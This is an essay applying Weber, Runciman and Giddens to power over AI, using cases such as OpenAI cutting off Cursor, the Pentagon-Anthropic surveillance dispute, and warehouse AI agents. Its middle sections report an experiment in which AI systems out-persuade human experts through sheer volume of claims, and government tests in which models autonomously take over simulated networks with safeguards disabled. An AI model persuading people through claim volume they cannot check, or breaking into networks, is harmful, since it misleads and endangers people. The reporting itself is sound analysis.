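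The letter's signatories write, in the passage that thezvi reprints, that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If that is true, a developer can refuse any customer it likes but cannot act on its own wish to slow down. Weber defines power by whether an actor's will would prevail, so no single company would have power over the pace of development. A sceptic can reply that a company may always stop if it accepts the loss, as can most people who say that a market leaves them no choice.

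Employees have also formed parties inside their own firms. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an earlier letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The campaign fits Weber's concept of party because a company has an order and a staff, and members of the staff were trying to influence their management. It falls outside Mann's category of political power, which he reserves for states.

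### Monopoly and the right to command

Class, status and party describe the groups that form around power but do little to explain how the powerful get other people to comply. Weber addresses this in *Economy and Society*, where he treats domination as a special case of power and contrasts two opposite types, which Schwarz sets out in lecture slides on Weber's concepts. In the first, people comply because of a constellation of interests, especially when the other side has a monopoly. In the second, they comply with authority, where one side has the power to command and the other has a duty to obey. Weber's example of the first is a large bank that can dictate conditions to borrowers because they need its credit. The borrowers act freely, and both sides act in their own interest. An example of the second is a conscript, who has a duty to obey his officer's orders whether or not they suit him.

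Gabriel (2018), in *Macht*, quotes Weber's definition of authority as a right to obedience that exists independently of any interest. She also quotes his statement that every genuine relation of domination contains some minimum interest in obeying. The two statements are compatible. A conscript's interest in obeying may well be fear or pay, but his officer would still have a right to his obedience if the conscript stopped caring about either.

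OpenAI's August 2026 decision about the coding program Cursor is a good test of this contrast. Cursor helps people write code and lets them choose among AI models. The Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia write that Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now includes his AI firm xAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed date of November 12.

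In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explains why it is cancelling its contract with Cursor. It says it cannot be confident that SpaceX will respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies have broken contracts before. It also says its upcoming model, Astra, makes it more responsible for how customers use its technology. The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said Cursor would get no future models.

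OpenAI thus had a right to withdraw its own service, but it could not tell Cursor's programmers what to build or order SpaceX to sell the company. The terms of service look more like commands, because customers must follow them and a court might enforce them. But customers accept them in return for access and can escape them by leaving, which a conscript cannot do with his officer's orders.

OpenAI did not have a monopoly either. Fortune (2026) names coding tools from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google as competitors, besides OpenAI's own Codex, and reports that SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for months. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reports that developers could keep using the OpenAI models that Cursor supports if they supplied their own API keys, which link a program to a customer's OpenAI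 account. The immediate loss for these developers was therefore one of convenience.

How much power OpenAI showed also depends on what it wanted. If it wanted to keep Astra out of a rival's package, refusing to supply it was enough. If it wanted SpaceX to honour its terms, cancelling the contract was closer to giving up on that aim. IDC describes model access as a "competitive instrument" and thinks the withdrawal strengthens Codex. OpenAI does not give that as a reason, and gaining from the decision would not make its distrust of Musk any less real. On any of these readings, the decision is a rather weak form of domination through interests.

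This monopoly power would be stronger if Astra could do something that Cursor's customers needed and no other model could do. A developer's monopoly can therefore grow or disappear with a single release by the developer or a competitor, whereas a right to command does not depend on having the best product. Weber also saw that people might prefer to live under authority, because explicit duties of obedience have limits, while nobody has written down the limits of what a monopolist may demand. OpenAI acknowledges that its decision most affects the developers who rely on its models in Cursor, but those developers were not parties to the contract that governed the decision.

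In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went beyond bargaining. Any large buyer can threaten to take its business elsewhere without any special right, but officially declaring a supplier to be a risk requires the powers of an office. Even that declaration was not a command that Anthropic was bound to carry out. States and companies can press one another in many ways that fall between a monopolist's market power and a commander's authority.

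### The test cases by group

Rationing and pricing access changes people's class situation, because it alters what they can do on a market and at what price. If a developer reserves places for people with the right qualifications, access also depends on status. Cutting off a customer changes the class situation of its owners first and its employees soon after. How far the developer dominates its customers depends on whether they can find another supplier in time. A firm that can switch models over a weekend is only inconvenienced, but the developer already dominated a firm that can't, much as Weber's bank dominates its borrowers.

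Shaping what a model tells its users doesn't fit neatly under class, status or party. It comes under party when the developer plans to influence a collective decision, for example by adjusting how the model answers questions about a candidate in the month before an election. Weber includes suggestion and the force of speech among party methods, so this would be an old method at a much larger scale. A model might also affect status by changing which ways of life people admire. But a developer might shift its users' opinions by accident, or only because pleasant answers keep them subscribed. Class situation explains the developer's motive in the second case, but none of the three terms describes the change in the users' opinions in either case.

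Using AI to watch and direct people belongs mostly to Weber's account of domination, rather than to class, status and party. A police force acts on a right to command. So does a warehouse employer during a shift, although workers accept that right because they need the wage. Party is involved indirectly. Weber defines law by the existence of a staff who will use compulsion to uphold an order, and parties compete to control that staff. AI surveillance makes the staff more effective, so controlling it becomes more valuable to them.

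When AI agents do the work of a staff, the staff's class situation changes first, because the market value of their services falls. If parties exist to influence a staff and recruit it from their followers, they would have fewer people to win over in a ministry that runs on AI agents, and would turn to whoever instructs the agents. Weber's view that rulers depend on their staffs also raises a larger question about obedience, which the concepts of class, status and party can't answer.

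Control of AI itself is not the kind of thing that class, status and party classify, which is the last of the four possible verdicts. The groups it helps or harms include classes, status groups and parties.

### Whether the scheme could detect anything new

A critic may object that Weber's terms fit AI only because they would fit anything. If power can rest on any basis, no invention can fall outside the definition, so the fit is no evidence that AI is an old kind of power. The terms also fit railways and the telegraph, which changed class situations and gave rise to lobbies.

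Weber's treatment of slaves gives the critic some support. He denies that slaves are a class, because their fate does not depend on a chance to use goods or services for themselves on a market, and then calls them a status group. This is defensible, since he allows for negative as well as positive honour. Still, he sometimes seems to use "status group" for whatever "class" leaves out. A historian who used the term that way could classify the users of an AI system, or its victims, as a status group without learning anything about them.

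The critic is right about the sources of power, and Weber's three terms don't show that AI is nothing new. But Weber also made testable claims about groups. He expected rapid technical change to make class more important and status less important. If access to the strongest models came to depend mainly on rank or political loyalty while the technology was still changing fast, he would have been wrong about the most important case since industrialization.

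Events could also produce a group that none of Weber's terms describes. One place to look is Fourcade and Healy's classification situations, provided the ranking works outside a market. Suppose a police force uses an AI system to score residents and stops the high scorers more often. These people share an important cause of their life chances, but that cause is not a market, so they are not a class. The score is secret, so their neighbours cannot think less of them for it, and they have no common style of life. Calling them a status group would therefore use the term as a catch-all again. They have never met and have no plan, so they are not a party. They are a better candidate for a fourth grouping than the owners of AI companies, whom Weber would have recognized at once. However, police forces were already scoring people with much simpler software before today's AI systems existed.

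## Runciman's means of production, persuasion and coercion

Weber thought that power could rest on almost anything and never listed its bases. Runciman started from Weber, but in the second volume of *A Treatise on Social Theory* (1989) he argues that there are only three kinds of power, economic, ideological and coercive, which come from control of the means of production, persuasion and coercion respectively. Anyone who thinks AI gives its controllers a new kind of power therefore disagrees more clearly with Runciman than with Mann, who presented his four sources as a model rather than a firm theory.

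### Roles, practices and systacts

Runciman holds that societies consist of people in roles. In a 1986 lecture, *W.G. Runciman on the tendency of human societies to form varieties*, he describes institutions as sets of practices that follow rules. A role, such as landlord, judge or priest, is a part that these practices define. It outlasts the person who holds it. A judge's powers, for example, belong to the post, which exists even when vacant. In early bands of hunters, the strongest or most persuasive member might often get his way, but he had no office to hand on.

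In *From Nature to Culture, from Culture to Society*, Runciman (2001) imagines how each kind of institutional power might have begun. A household with spare food lends some to others in a bad year, and people come to recognize debtors and creditors. A diviner gathers followers around a shrine, and a rule settles who will succeed him. A formidable warrior acquires a permanent retinue and no longer has to prove his strength in every quarrel. In each case a personal advantage has turned into a role with its own rewards and sanctions. Runciman places every role on three axes, which measure its economic, ideological and coercive power, so a medieval bishop who owned estates and kept a prison would have had some of each.

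The basic units of Runciman's theory of social evolution are practices, such as paying wages for labour or inheriting a title. In the volume's second chapter, *Social relations* (online edition, 2011), he explains that one role may involve different practices in different places, and that one practice may belong to several roles. A practice spreads when it helps people whose roles involve it compete for power. If employers who pay wages do better than lords who rely on serfs, wage labour will become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Runciman considers this process analogous to natural selection but not a case of it.

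Runciman uses the word "systact" for a group of people whose roles give them a similar place in the distribution of power. He coined it to avoid deciding in advance whether wealth, honour or force holds the group together, whereas "class" implies that wealth does. Giddens (1990), in *A hard struggle for social evolution*, a review of Runciman's book, notes that classes, castes, estates and interest groups are all systacts and cannot see what the term adds to "group" or "category". For most purposes he is right. But a neutral word has some use for describing AI researchers, who are both well paid and widely admired, because calling them a class assumes that their pay matters more.

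### Why three and no more

In his London Review of Books review of the volume, *A Treatise on Social Theory. Vol. II*, the historian Perry Anderson writes that for Runciman power comes in "three and only three sorts", and calls this an axiom derived from Weber. Runciman supports it by arguing that the three kinds always depend on one another but none reduces to another, and that people everywhere strive for wealth, prestige and force, with each desire having as much effect as the others. To readers who doubt that prestige matters so much, he replies that Locke thought reputation the most important motive for human action.

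Neither argument shows that the list is complete. If no kind of power reduces to another, there are at least three kinds, but there could be a fourth. The argument from motives would rule out a fourth only if people wanted nothing else that others could use to control them. Safety and knowledge might be such things, so Runciman would have to show that each is really a matter of wealth, prestige or force.

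Runciman's count of three means is closer to a definition than to a finding. He wanted the theory to be scientific, and in the book's *Preface* (online edition, 2011) he writes that its success depends on the accuracy of its observations and the validity of its causal hypotheses. But he also defines a kind of society there as a way of distributing the means of production, persuasion and coercion. Someone who searches the historical record with that definition cannot find a society built on a fourth means, because the definition has no category for one. Mann, who covered much of the same history, counted armed force separately from the state.

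Historians could disprove some of Runciman's other claims by finding a society that lacked one of the three kinds of power, or by finding that two of them never varied independently. A definition can also fail by being stretched. If AI fits the three means only when we change what production, persuasion or coercion meant before, the list will still be complete but less informative.

### Access, surveillance and AI agents

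Charging for access to a model and cutting a customer off both belong to the means of production. Anderson objects that Runciman treats exchange as the fundamental economic practice and neglects production. The objection doesn't affect the classification of AI access, because the customer is buying a service. A low price is an inducement and a closed account is a sanction. When OpenAI gave Cursor notice under their contract, it used a sanction that came with the role of supplier and that any other chief executive of OpenAI could also have used.

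Runciman's scheme would classify surveillance by the role of whoever uses it. He mentions "proprietors, priests, or police" as exercising institutional domination, and all three could use the same AI system to watch people. The police would use it to strengthen their means of coercion, and a warehouse owner would use it to strengthen the means of production. A sect that monitored what its members read would be protecting its hold on their beliefs, which belongs under persuasion.

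AI agents are harder to place in Runciman's scheme, because his societies consist of people in roles. When an AI agent assesses taxes, it carries out the practices of a tax inspector, but no one holds the post. The power to tax still belongs to the ministry and its officials, so using the agent changes who holds which role but doesn't add a fourth means of power to production, persuasion and coercion.

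### Persuasion and the experiments

Persuasion is harder to fit into the scheme, because Runciman has a narrow idea of it. According to Anderson, he treats deference as the fundamental practice of ideological power and lists eight forms of that power: purity and pollution, hereditary status, sacred rank, ethnicity, age group, genealogy, occupation and charisma. Each gives people a reason to defer to someone. A chatbot has no ancestry or sacred rank, so if it changes people's minds, it may do so in some other way.

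In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers counted only the change in agreement beyond that group's.

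| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
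| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in each expert group could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people.

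The AI systems won largely by saying more. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

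In a fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, participants talked to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects on opinion had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, where it is much easier to hold someone's attention for 14 minutes than during an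 election. They were also strangers to their persuaders, and experienced politicians or salespeople might have done better than debaters. A campaign that relied on one conversation per voter would gain little that lasted. A company whose chatbot people consult every week has many more chances to persuade them, although these experiments did not test weekly contact.

This persuasion does not seem to work through deference. The AI systems did not need listeners to respect their rank, and the number of claims they made explained most of their advantage over human persuaders. If ideological power in Runciman's sense must work through deference, these experiments found a kind of persuasion that his list does not include.

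However, he did not always write as if it must. In a passage on empires, which michaelgheller reproduces in *Runciman on Empire's improbable perpetuity*, Runciman gives control of the means of persuasion to teachers, ecclesiastics, missionaries, propagandists and local notables. Propagandists can persuade people who have never heard of them. This wider reading easily covers AI, and it seems better because it also keeps newspapers in the scheme.

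A harder problem is that the experiments measured influence between two parties in a conversation, whereas Runciman's subject is the power attached to roles. In *Social Evolutionism* (1999), a reply to a critic, he regrets that his second volume did not explore in any detail how influence between persons relates to institutional power. A chatbot can influence someone by persuading them, as a clever friend might, but the institutional power belongs to whoever decides what the chatbot argues for.

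Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar distinction between those who use persuasive AI and those who supply it. Rich campaigns might gain most if they had better access than their rivals. But even if both sides had equal access, the developer could favour one by deciding which positions its models would defend. Press owners and broadcasters have long had similar power over the campaigns that needed them. The researchers also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer opponents, which would make control of the means of persuasion less concentrated.

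### Coercion and the simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first to complete a second simulation, in 3 of 10.

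The institute then built harder networks. On December 1 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the hardest of them in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

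These tests were easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and no human defenders tried to stop them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports a mistake in the set-up that gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. Outside the laboratory, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

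Whether disabling a computer system is coercion depends on how closely coercion is tied to the body, and Runciman ties it quite closely. Among the inequalities in early bands, he lists material goods, influence and prestige, and the ability "to inflict or resist physical violence". The seven forms of coercive power in the *Treatise* are all kinds of armed force, from conscript armies to foreign mercenaries. On this strict reading, someone who shuts down a benefits office has coerced nobody, even if claimants go without money for food.

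The strict reading, which limits coercion to physical force against people, leaves out too much. Raiders who burn a village's grain and threaten to return for the rest coerce the villagers without touching them. A group that disables a hospital's computers and demands obedience before it will restore them does much the same. Both damage other people's property and threaten more damage to get what they want. This differs from cutting off a customer, because the attacker breaks something the victim had a right to keep using.

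For Runciman, coercive power has to belong to a role, so the ability to do damage is not enough. A lone hacker who disables a ministry for a week is more like a robber than a general. An army's cyber unit already has a coercive role, and a model that can take over networks would be one more weapon for it. An AI developer would acquire such a role only if it repeatedly threatened such attacks and other organizations learned to obey it, as people once learned to obey the warrior with a retinue. The institute's results show that the weapon is becoming available, but not that OpenAI has coercive power, since a company that sells a model with its safeguards on is still a supplier.

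### New roles and perhaps a new type of society

Control of advanced AI therefore falls under all three of Runciman's existing kinds of power, provided that persuasion covers more than deference and coercion covers more than violence against people. Newspapers and the burning of crops would have required the same broader definitions, so the need for them suggests that Runciman's wording is too narrow more than it suggests a fourth kind of power.

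Runciman expected roles, practices and whole societies to keep changing. In *Social relations*, he denies that there is a "periodic table" of roles and says that cultural evolution is open-ended. The developer of a general-purpose model may already hold a new role, because it can supply rival campaigns or companies with the same model and decide for all of them what the model will refuse to do. An arms maker can also sell to both sides in a war, but it usually cannot change how the guns work after the sale.

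Runciman classifies societies by how they combine their forms of power. Anderson counts eight economic forms in Runciman's book, including slavery, serfdom and wage labour, along with eight ideological and seven coercive forms. That makes about 450 possible combinations, but Runciman recognizes only 14 actual types, four of which existed before there were states. He assigns industrial nations to four of the 14: liberal-democratic capitalist, authoritarian, state socialist and racist. The racist case is South Africa under apartheid.

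Advanced AI might produce another type if it changed who held the three means. In the empires Runciman describes, planters and financiers controlled production, teachers and missionaries controlled persuasion, and generals and governors controlled coercion, so the centre needed all of them to cooperate. If one small group ran the AI systems that most businesses depended on, decided what information those systems gave the public, and commanded the police and army that used them, it would need far less cooperation from others.

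However, holding all three means would not by itself make the society a new type. Runciman imagines a monarch with title to all of a society's material resources, unchallenged ideological supremacy and total control of the means of coercion, but adds that such monarchs might rule through very different practices. A government that took over the AI developers might be state socialist, the type in which the centre controls economic life. To call it a new type, we would have to point to new practices, for instance that its rulers could manage without most of the workers, teachers and soldiers on whom earlier rulers relied.

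No AI company is close to this position. Companies have a large share of one new means of production and a growing share of the means of persuasion, but states still command the armed forces. If the new type of society appears, it seems more likely to arise through a state that controls developers than through a developer that acquires an army.

### The objections to Runciman's evolution

Most of Runciman's critics have criticized his theory of social evolution. Anderson argues that genes mutate at random, whereas people invent new practices on purpose. Bismarck introduced social insurance for political reasons, and it spread for political reasons too, so a theory that treats the invention as an accident misses half the explanation. Anderson also finds that "selection" is often only another name for what a historian would already say about who was stronger. Giddens agrees that the historical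 material makes perfect sense without the concepts of adaptation or competitive advantage.

Runciman later conceded part of this. In *From Nature to Culture, from Culture to Society* (2001), he wrote that innovations in social evolution are likely to be conscious and deliberate, but insisted that the reasons for an innovation do not explain its success. OpenAI, for example, designed its products deliberately, but its intentions would not explain why one way of selling access displaced another.

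Someone who accepts these objections and rejects every comparison with Darwin can still sort power into economic, ideological and coercive kinds, as Weber's readers did before Runciman wrote. The objections would weaken any prediction that AI practices must spread because they give their users an advantage, since governments and voters can anticipate a practice and forbid it.

Other objections apply to the classification itself. Anderson points out that almost all of the 450 combinations never appear, and that Runciman does not explain why. The types Runciman does recognize follow a sequence from hunting bands through farming to industry, so he seems to have derived them from economic history when he should have derived them from the three kinds of power. Anderson also complains that Runciman reduces religion to the authority priests get from it and leaves out the meaning believers find in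 it. An AI system that gave people companionship or a sense of purpose would raise the same difficulty, since whoever controlled it might strongly influence its users without making them deferential.

The most damaging objection for our purposes is Anderson's observation that Runciman's "mode of production" covers relations between people, such as wage labour and slavery, but excludes the tools and techniques with which they produce. Runciman can therefore class nineteenth-century Latin American states, which had railways and modern rifles, as feudal alongside medieval France. He could answer that landlords dominated peasants in both places and that his subject was domination. But since railways made no difference to his classification, AI probably would not have added a new kind of power to it either, whatever its effects.

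## Giddens's allocative and authoritative resources

Giddens devotes half of his classification to control of material things, whereas Runciman left tools and techniques out of his account of production. In *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), Giddens distinguishes two types of resource that people draw on in whatever they do. Allocative resources give them dominion over material facilities, including goods and the natural forces used to produce them. Authoritative resources give them dominion over the activities of other people. A medieval lord's fields and mill were allocative resources, while his ability to summon his tenants for the harvest was an authoritative one.

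Giddens divides resources into only two categories, allocative (control over things) and authoritative (control over people). AI seems hard to classify this way because a data centre is a material facility, but a system running in it can direct the work of a thousand warehouse workers.

### Power as getting things done

Giddens defines power as "transformative capacity", the ability to intervene in events and change them. He would therefore say that a crane driver has power over the crane, which Weber's definition rules out. In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) calls power the means of getting things done and warns against treating it as inherently divisive. A chemist who finds a new drug with the help of AI has gained power in this sense even if nobody else has lost any. So the claim that AI makes its users more powerful is true for Giddens almost by definition, but it does not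 establish who is subject to whom.

Giddens uses the narrower concept of domination for lasting relations of autonomy and dependence between people. A software firm whose only product runs on a developer's model depends on that developer even if the developer never closes its account. Domination need not involve a decision. Giddens thinks that power is most durable when it runs "silently through the repetition of institutionalized practices", so that people never even consider some of their options. If every ministry drafted its plans with the same two or three models, a policy that those models seldom suggested might never reach a minister, even though nobody had decided to withhold it.

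In the opening chapter of *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens says that resources are the media through which people exercise power, not power itself. A developer that owns chips but has no electricity to run them gains little from them. He also separates an organization's power from that of the people who run it. A large corporation commands extensive allocative and authoritative resources, but its chief executive gets a particular result only if other people comply. Executives often say that they can do far less than outsiders imagine, and Giddens thinks there is some truth in this. By the same reasoning, an AI company's chief executive could not use all of the company's power at will.

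### Why neither resource comes first

Giddens thinks allocative resources never had the determining role that Marx and theories of social evolution gave them. Marx explained history mainly by the growth of productive forces, and the evolutionary theories explained it by how well societies adapted to their environments. Giddens disputes a familiar Marxist account in which administration began once farmers produced a surplus that could feed scribes and officials. He argues that somebody has to coordinate a surplus before it can support anyone, and that officials often appeared where many of their subjects were desperately poor, perhaps because the officials had taken what little there was. In those cases, the ability to organize people did not follow from material plenty.

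Giddens holds that history has no prime movers, so command over people does not explain everything, and historians have to work out how allocative and authoritative resources combined in each case. In practice, he gives somewhat more weight to authoritative resources. He grants that technology directly affects how many allocative resources a society can generate, but says that their concentration depends primarily on the factors that create authoritative resources.

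On Giddens's view, owning the most chips only partly explains who controls AI, even though the industry spends so much on them. A company must also get lenders, suppliers, researchers and customers to work together for years, and two companies with the same hardware might differ greatly in how well they do that. One could object that owning the hardware is most of what brings these groups together, since researchers and customers go where the computing power is. Giddens could accept this, because he expects allocative and authoritative resources to help build each other. But this makes his claim that neither comes first difficult to refute. The claim would be in doubt if ownership of hardware reliably predicted who could direct other people, however well or badly the owners were organized.

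### Surveillance and power containers

Giddens regards surveillance as the key to expanding authoritative resources, and he uses the word for two activities. The first is collecting and storing coded information about people, which officials or managers can use to administer what those people do. States did this with writing long before they had electronic records. The second is supervising people directly, as a foreman does on an assembly line. The two tend to go together because good records help a supervisor decide whom to watch, and watching people produces more records.

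Giddens distinguishes the intensity of control from its scope. A traditional ruler's control was intense and narrow in scope, since he could put any subject to death but had almost no regular influence on how most subjects spent the day. Modern officials influence even intimate parts of daily life and seldom have to threaten anyone with death. Mann's contrast between despotic and infrastructural power is similar, but Giddens also applies his distinction to managers. They control much of what their employees do at work but very little of what they do elsewhere, and they cannot use force in either place.

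AI would mainly increase the scope of an employer's control. A foreman can watch only a few people closely, whereas an AI system could watch everyone in the building at once. The intensity of control would depend on what the employer can do to a worker who ignores an instruction, which depends on labour law and how easily the worker can find another job.

Giddens calls a setting a "power container" if it allows people to concentrate allocative and authoritative resources. Castles, manorial estates and above all cities were power containers in traditional societies. Firms, universities, hospitals and prisons are modern ones, and the nation-state is in many respects the most important. He thinks such settings build up authoritative resources in four ways. They make surveillance easier. They bring together many people whose work is not producing goods, such as clerks and administrators. They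 help rulers apply sanctions, especially armed force. And they help ideology spread, through schooling and even the layout of a city whose temples and palaces tower over everything else.

An AI company is a power container in the same way as any large firm. It concentrates hardware, skilled staff and information about its users, but it has no armed force, and the worst it can do to most people is close their accounts. A data centre on its own is a poor example, since it holds a lot of equipment but very few people. AI might, however, make power depend less on gathering people in one place. Giddens's containers work partly because people are easier to supervise when they are together, and he observed that electronic communication had already made immediate contact possible without physical presence. An employer with a capable AI system could supervise delivery drivers all over a country almost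 as closely as workers in a single hall. The concept would still apply, because Giddens allows for settings as large as a nation-state, but the size of a building would be a weaker indication of the power of the people who run it.

OpenAI's personal agents, the dots described earlier, are a fairly mild case of AI that watches people. A dot monitors its user's email and calendar, so it handles a continuing record of whom the user writes to and where the user will be. This record is close to the stored information in Giddens's account of surveillance. The other element of his account, direct supervision, is missing because the user gives the orders. An employer who gave all staff similar agents and read what they recorded would have both.

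The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over domestic mass surveillance, a less voluntary kind of watching. In Giddens's terms, a company that controlled an allocative resource refused to let a state turn it into an authoritative one. The refusal limited the state only as far as another supplier was hard to find, but it shows that different actors can control the two resources, whereas the kings and modern ministries Giddens describes mostly kept their own records.

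### The table of institutions

Giddens argues that all human interaction involves communicating meaning, using power and applying sanctions. He calls the corresponding features of a social system signification, domination and legitimation. Every institution has all three, and he classifies institutions by which one is primary. The AI cases in the last column are inferences from the scheme.

| Institutions | Leading element | Closest AI case |
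|---|---|---|
| Symbolic orders and modes of discourse | Signification, or shared meaning | Shaping what a model tells its users |
| Political institutions | Domination through authoritative resources | Watching and directing people |
| Economic institutions | Domination through allocative resources | Pricing access or cutting a customer off |
| Law and modes of sanction | Legitimation, or norms and penalties | Enforcing terms of service |

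Giddens defines politics much more broadly than Mann. He says that every organization has a political side, which is its ability to marshal authoritative resources. A state differs from other organizations because it rules a territory and can mobilize violence to sustain that rule. A company that writes rules for a billion users therefore has some political power in Giddens's sense, to the extent that the rules govern what those people do, but none in Mann's.

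The access cases are easy to classify. A model is a service that runs on expensive equipment, so a developer that sets its price or withdraws it is using an allocative resource. This may still affect what people do. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Sahay (2026) introduces an interview with Farrell, who has written with Abe Newman about "weaponized interdependence", in which whoever controls a centralized network uses it to coerce those who depend on it, as the United States has done with the SWIFT banking system. A government that made its AI developers threaten to disconnect foreign firms would be following the same pattern, using command over a material facility to control what people in other countries did.

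This is not unique to AI. A landlord uses his fields to make tenants obey, and an employer uses a factory to make workers turn up on time. If we classified resources by their final effect, nearly all power over people would count as authoritative and the distinction would be useless. It therefore has to refer to what someone commands directly. The landlord directly commands the land, and his tenants obey because they need it.

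Shaping what a model tells its users belongs beside schools and newspapers in the full table, not under either resource. A user who believes a model's slanted account of a war has not followed an instruction, so a scheme with only the two resources would have to stretch "command over activities" to cover the case. Power is still involved, because whoever controls a widely used model affects whose account of the war most people hear.

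When AI agents replace staff, the same work can depend on an allocative resource instead of an authoritative one. A tax office that directs two hundred clerks relies on an authoritative resource. If it uses AI agents to process the same files, it relies on a material facility, which is an allocative resource, although its demands still direct what taxpayers do. The office could collect the same amount of tax with far less command over its own employees.

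All five test cases therefore fit in Giddens's table, and control of AI falls under several of its categories. The difficult case combines two of these cases, because the AI agent takes over a supervisor's work but does not replace the people supervised.

### An AI agent that directs people

Suppose a warehouse company rents an AI agent that assigns tasks, moves workers between aisles and changes their break times. Because the agent is a manufactured thing, the company's command over it looks allocative. But the agent also does the work of a foreman, so the company's use of it to command workers looks authoritative.

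Giddens defined allocative and authoritative resources in two ways, and the AI agent would count as a different kind under each. In 1985 he sorted resources by what they give dominion over. The AI agent gives the company dominion over workers' activities, so it would count as authoritative. In *The Constitution of Society* he sorted them by where they come from. Authoritative resources "derive from the co-ordination of the activity of human agents", and allocative resources stem from control of material products. The company's new dominion comes largely from a product, which would make it allocative. The two definitions usually gave the same result as long as people did the coordinating.

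The historian William Sewell proposed a tidier version of Giddens's distinction in *A Theory of Structure* (1992). He complains that Giddens in effect defines resources as anything that can serve as a source of power, and he divides them instead into human and nonhuman resources. Human resources include physical strength, dexterity, knowledge and emotional commitments. Nonhuman resources are objects of any kind, alive or not, natural or manufactured. On this division, the warehouse's AI agent is plainly a nonhuman resource.

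Sewell tried to restate Giddens's classification in ordinary English, but he changed its basis. He sorts resources by whether they are human or nonhuman, whereas Giddens in 1985 sorted them by whether they are used to control people or material things. The two versions therefore disagree about a prison wall, which is nonhuman but is used to control people, and about a ploughman's strength, which is human but is applied to soil. The AI agent is like the prison wall, since someone uses it to control people. Sewell's version obscures that resemblance because it also groups the agent with tractors and sacks of grain. His version is better for asking whether a ruler depends on other people's strength and loyalty, and Giddens's is better for asking what the ruler controls.

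Sewell's list counts knowledge as a human resource, which makes AI models hard to classify. A model can do much of what a knowledgeable person can do, but nobody carries it in their head. However, Sewell already treats some of what people know as material, since he counts statute books, contracts and novels as resources that exist in particular times and places. A warehouse manual is also an object that tells people what to do. The AI agent differs from the manual because it can produce a new instruction for a situation that nobody foresaw. That makes it far more useful to the employer, but Sewell sets no limit on what a manufactured object can do.

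Another of Sewell's arguments better explains how an object can direct people. He argues that things become resources through "schemas", the shared conventions that tell people how to use and respond to them. The Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, had the potlatch, a ceremony in which a chief could gain prestige, allies and labour by giving away blankets. Without it, a large pile of Hudson Bay blankets would only have kept people warm. The AI agent also depends on conventions. A worker who gets a message on a handheld screen goes to aisle 14 because he has agreed to take orders from the company and knows that the message counts as one. A stranger who got the same message on their phone would not go. The software becomes an authoritative resource only where people already accept an employer's right to direct them.

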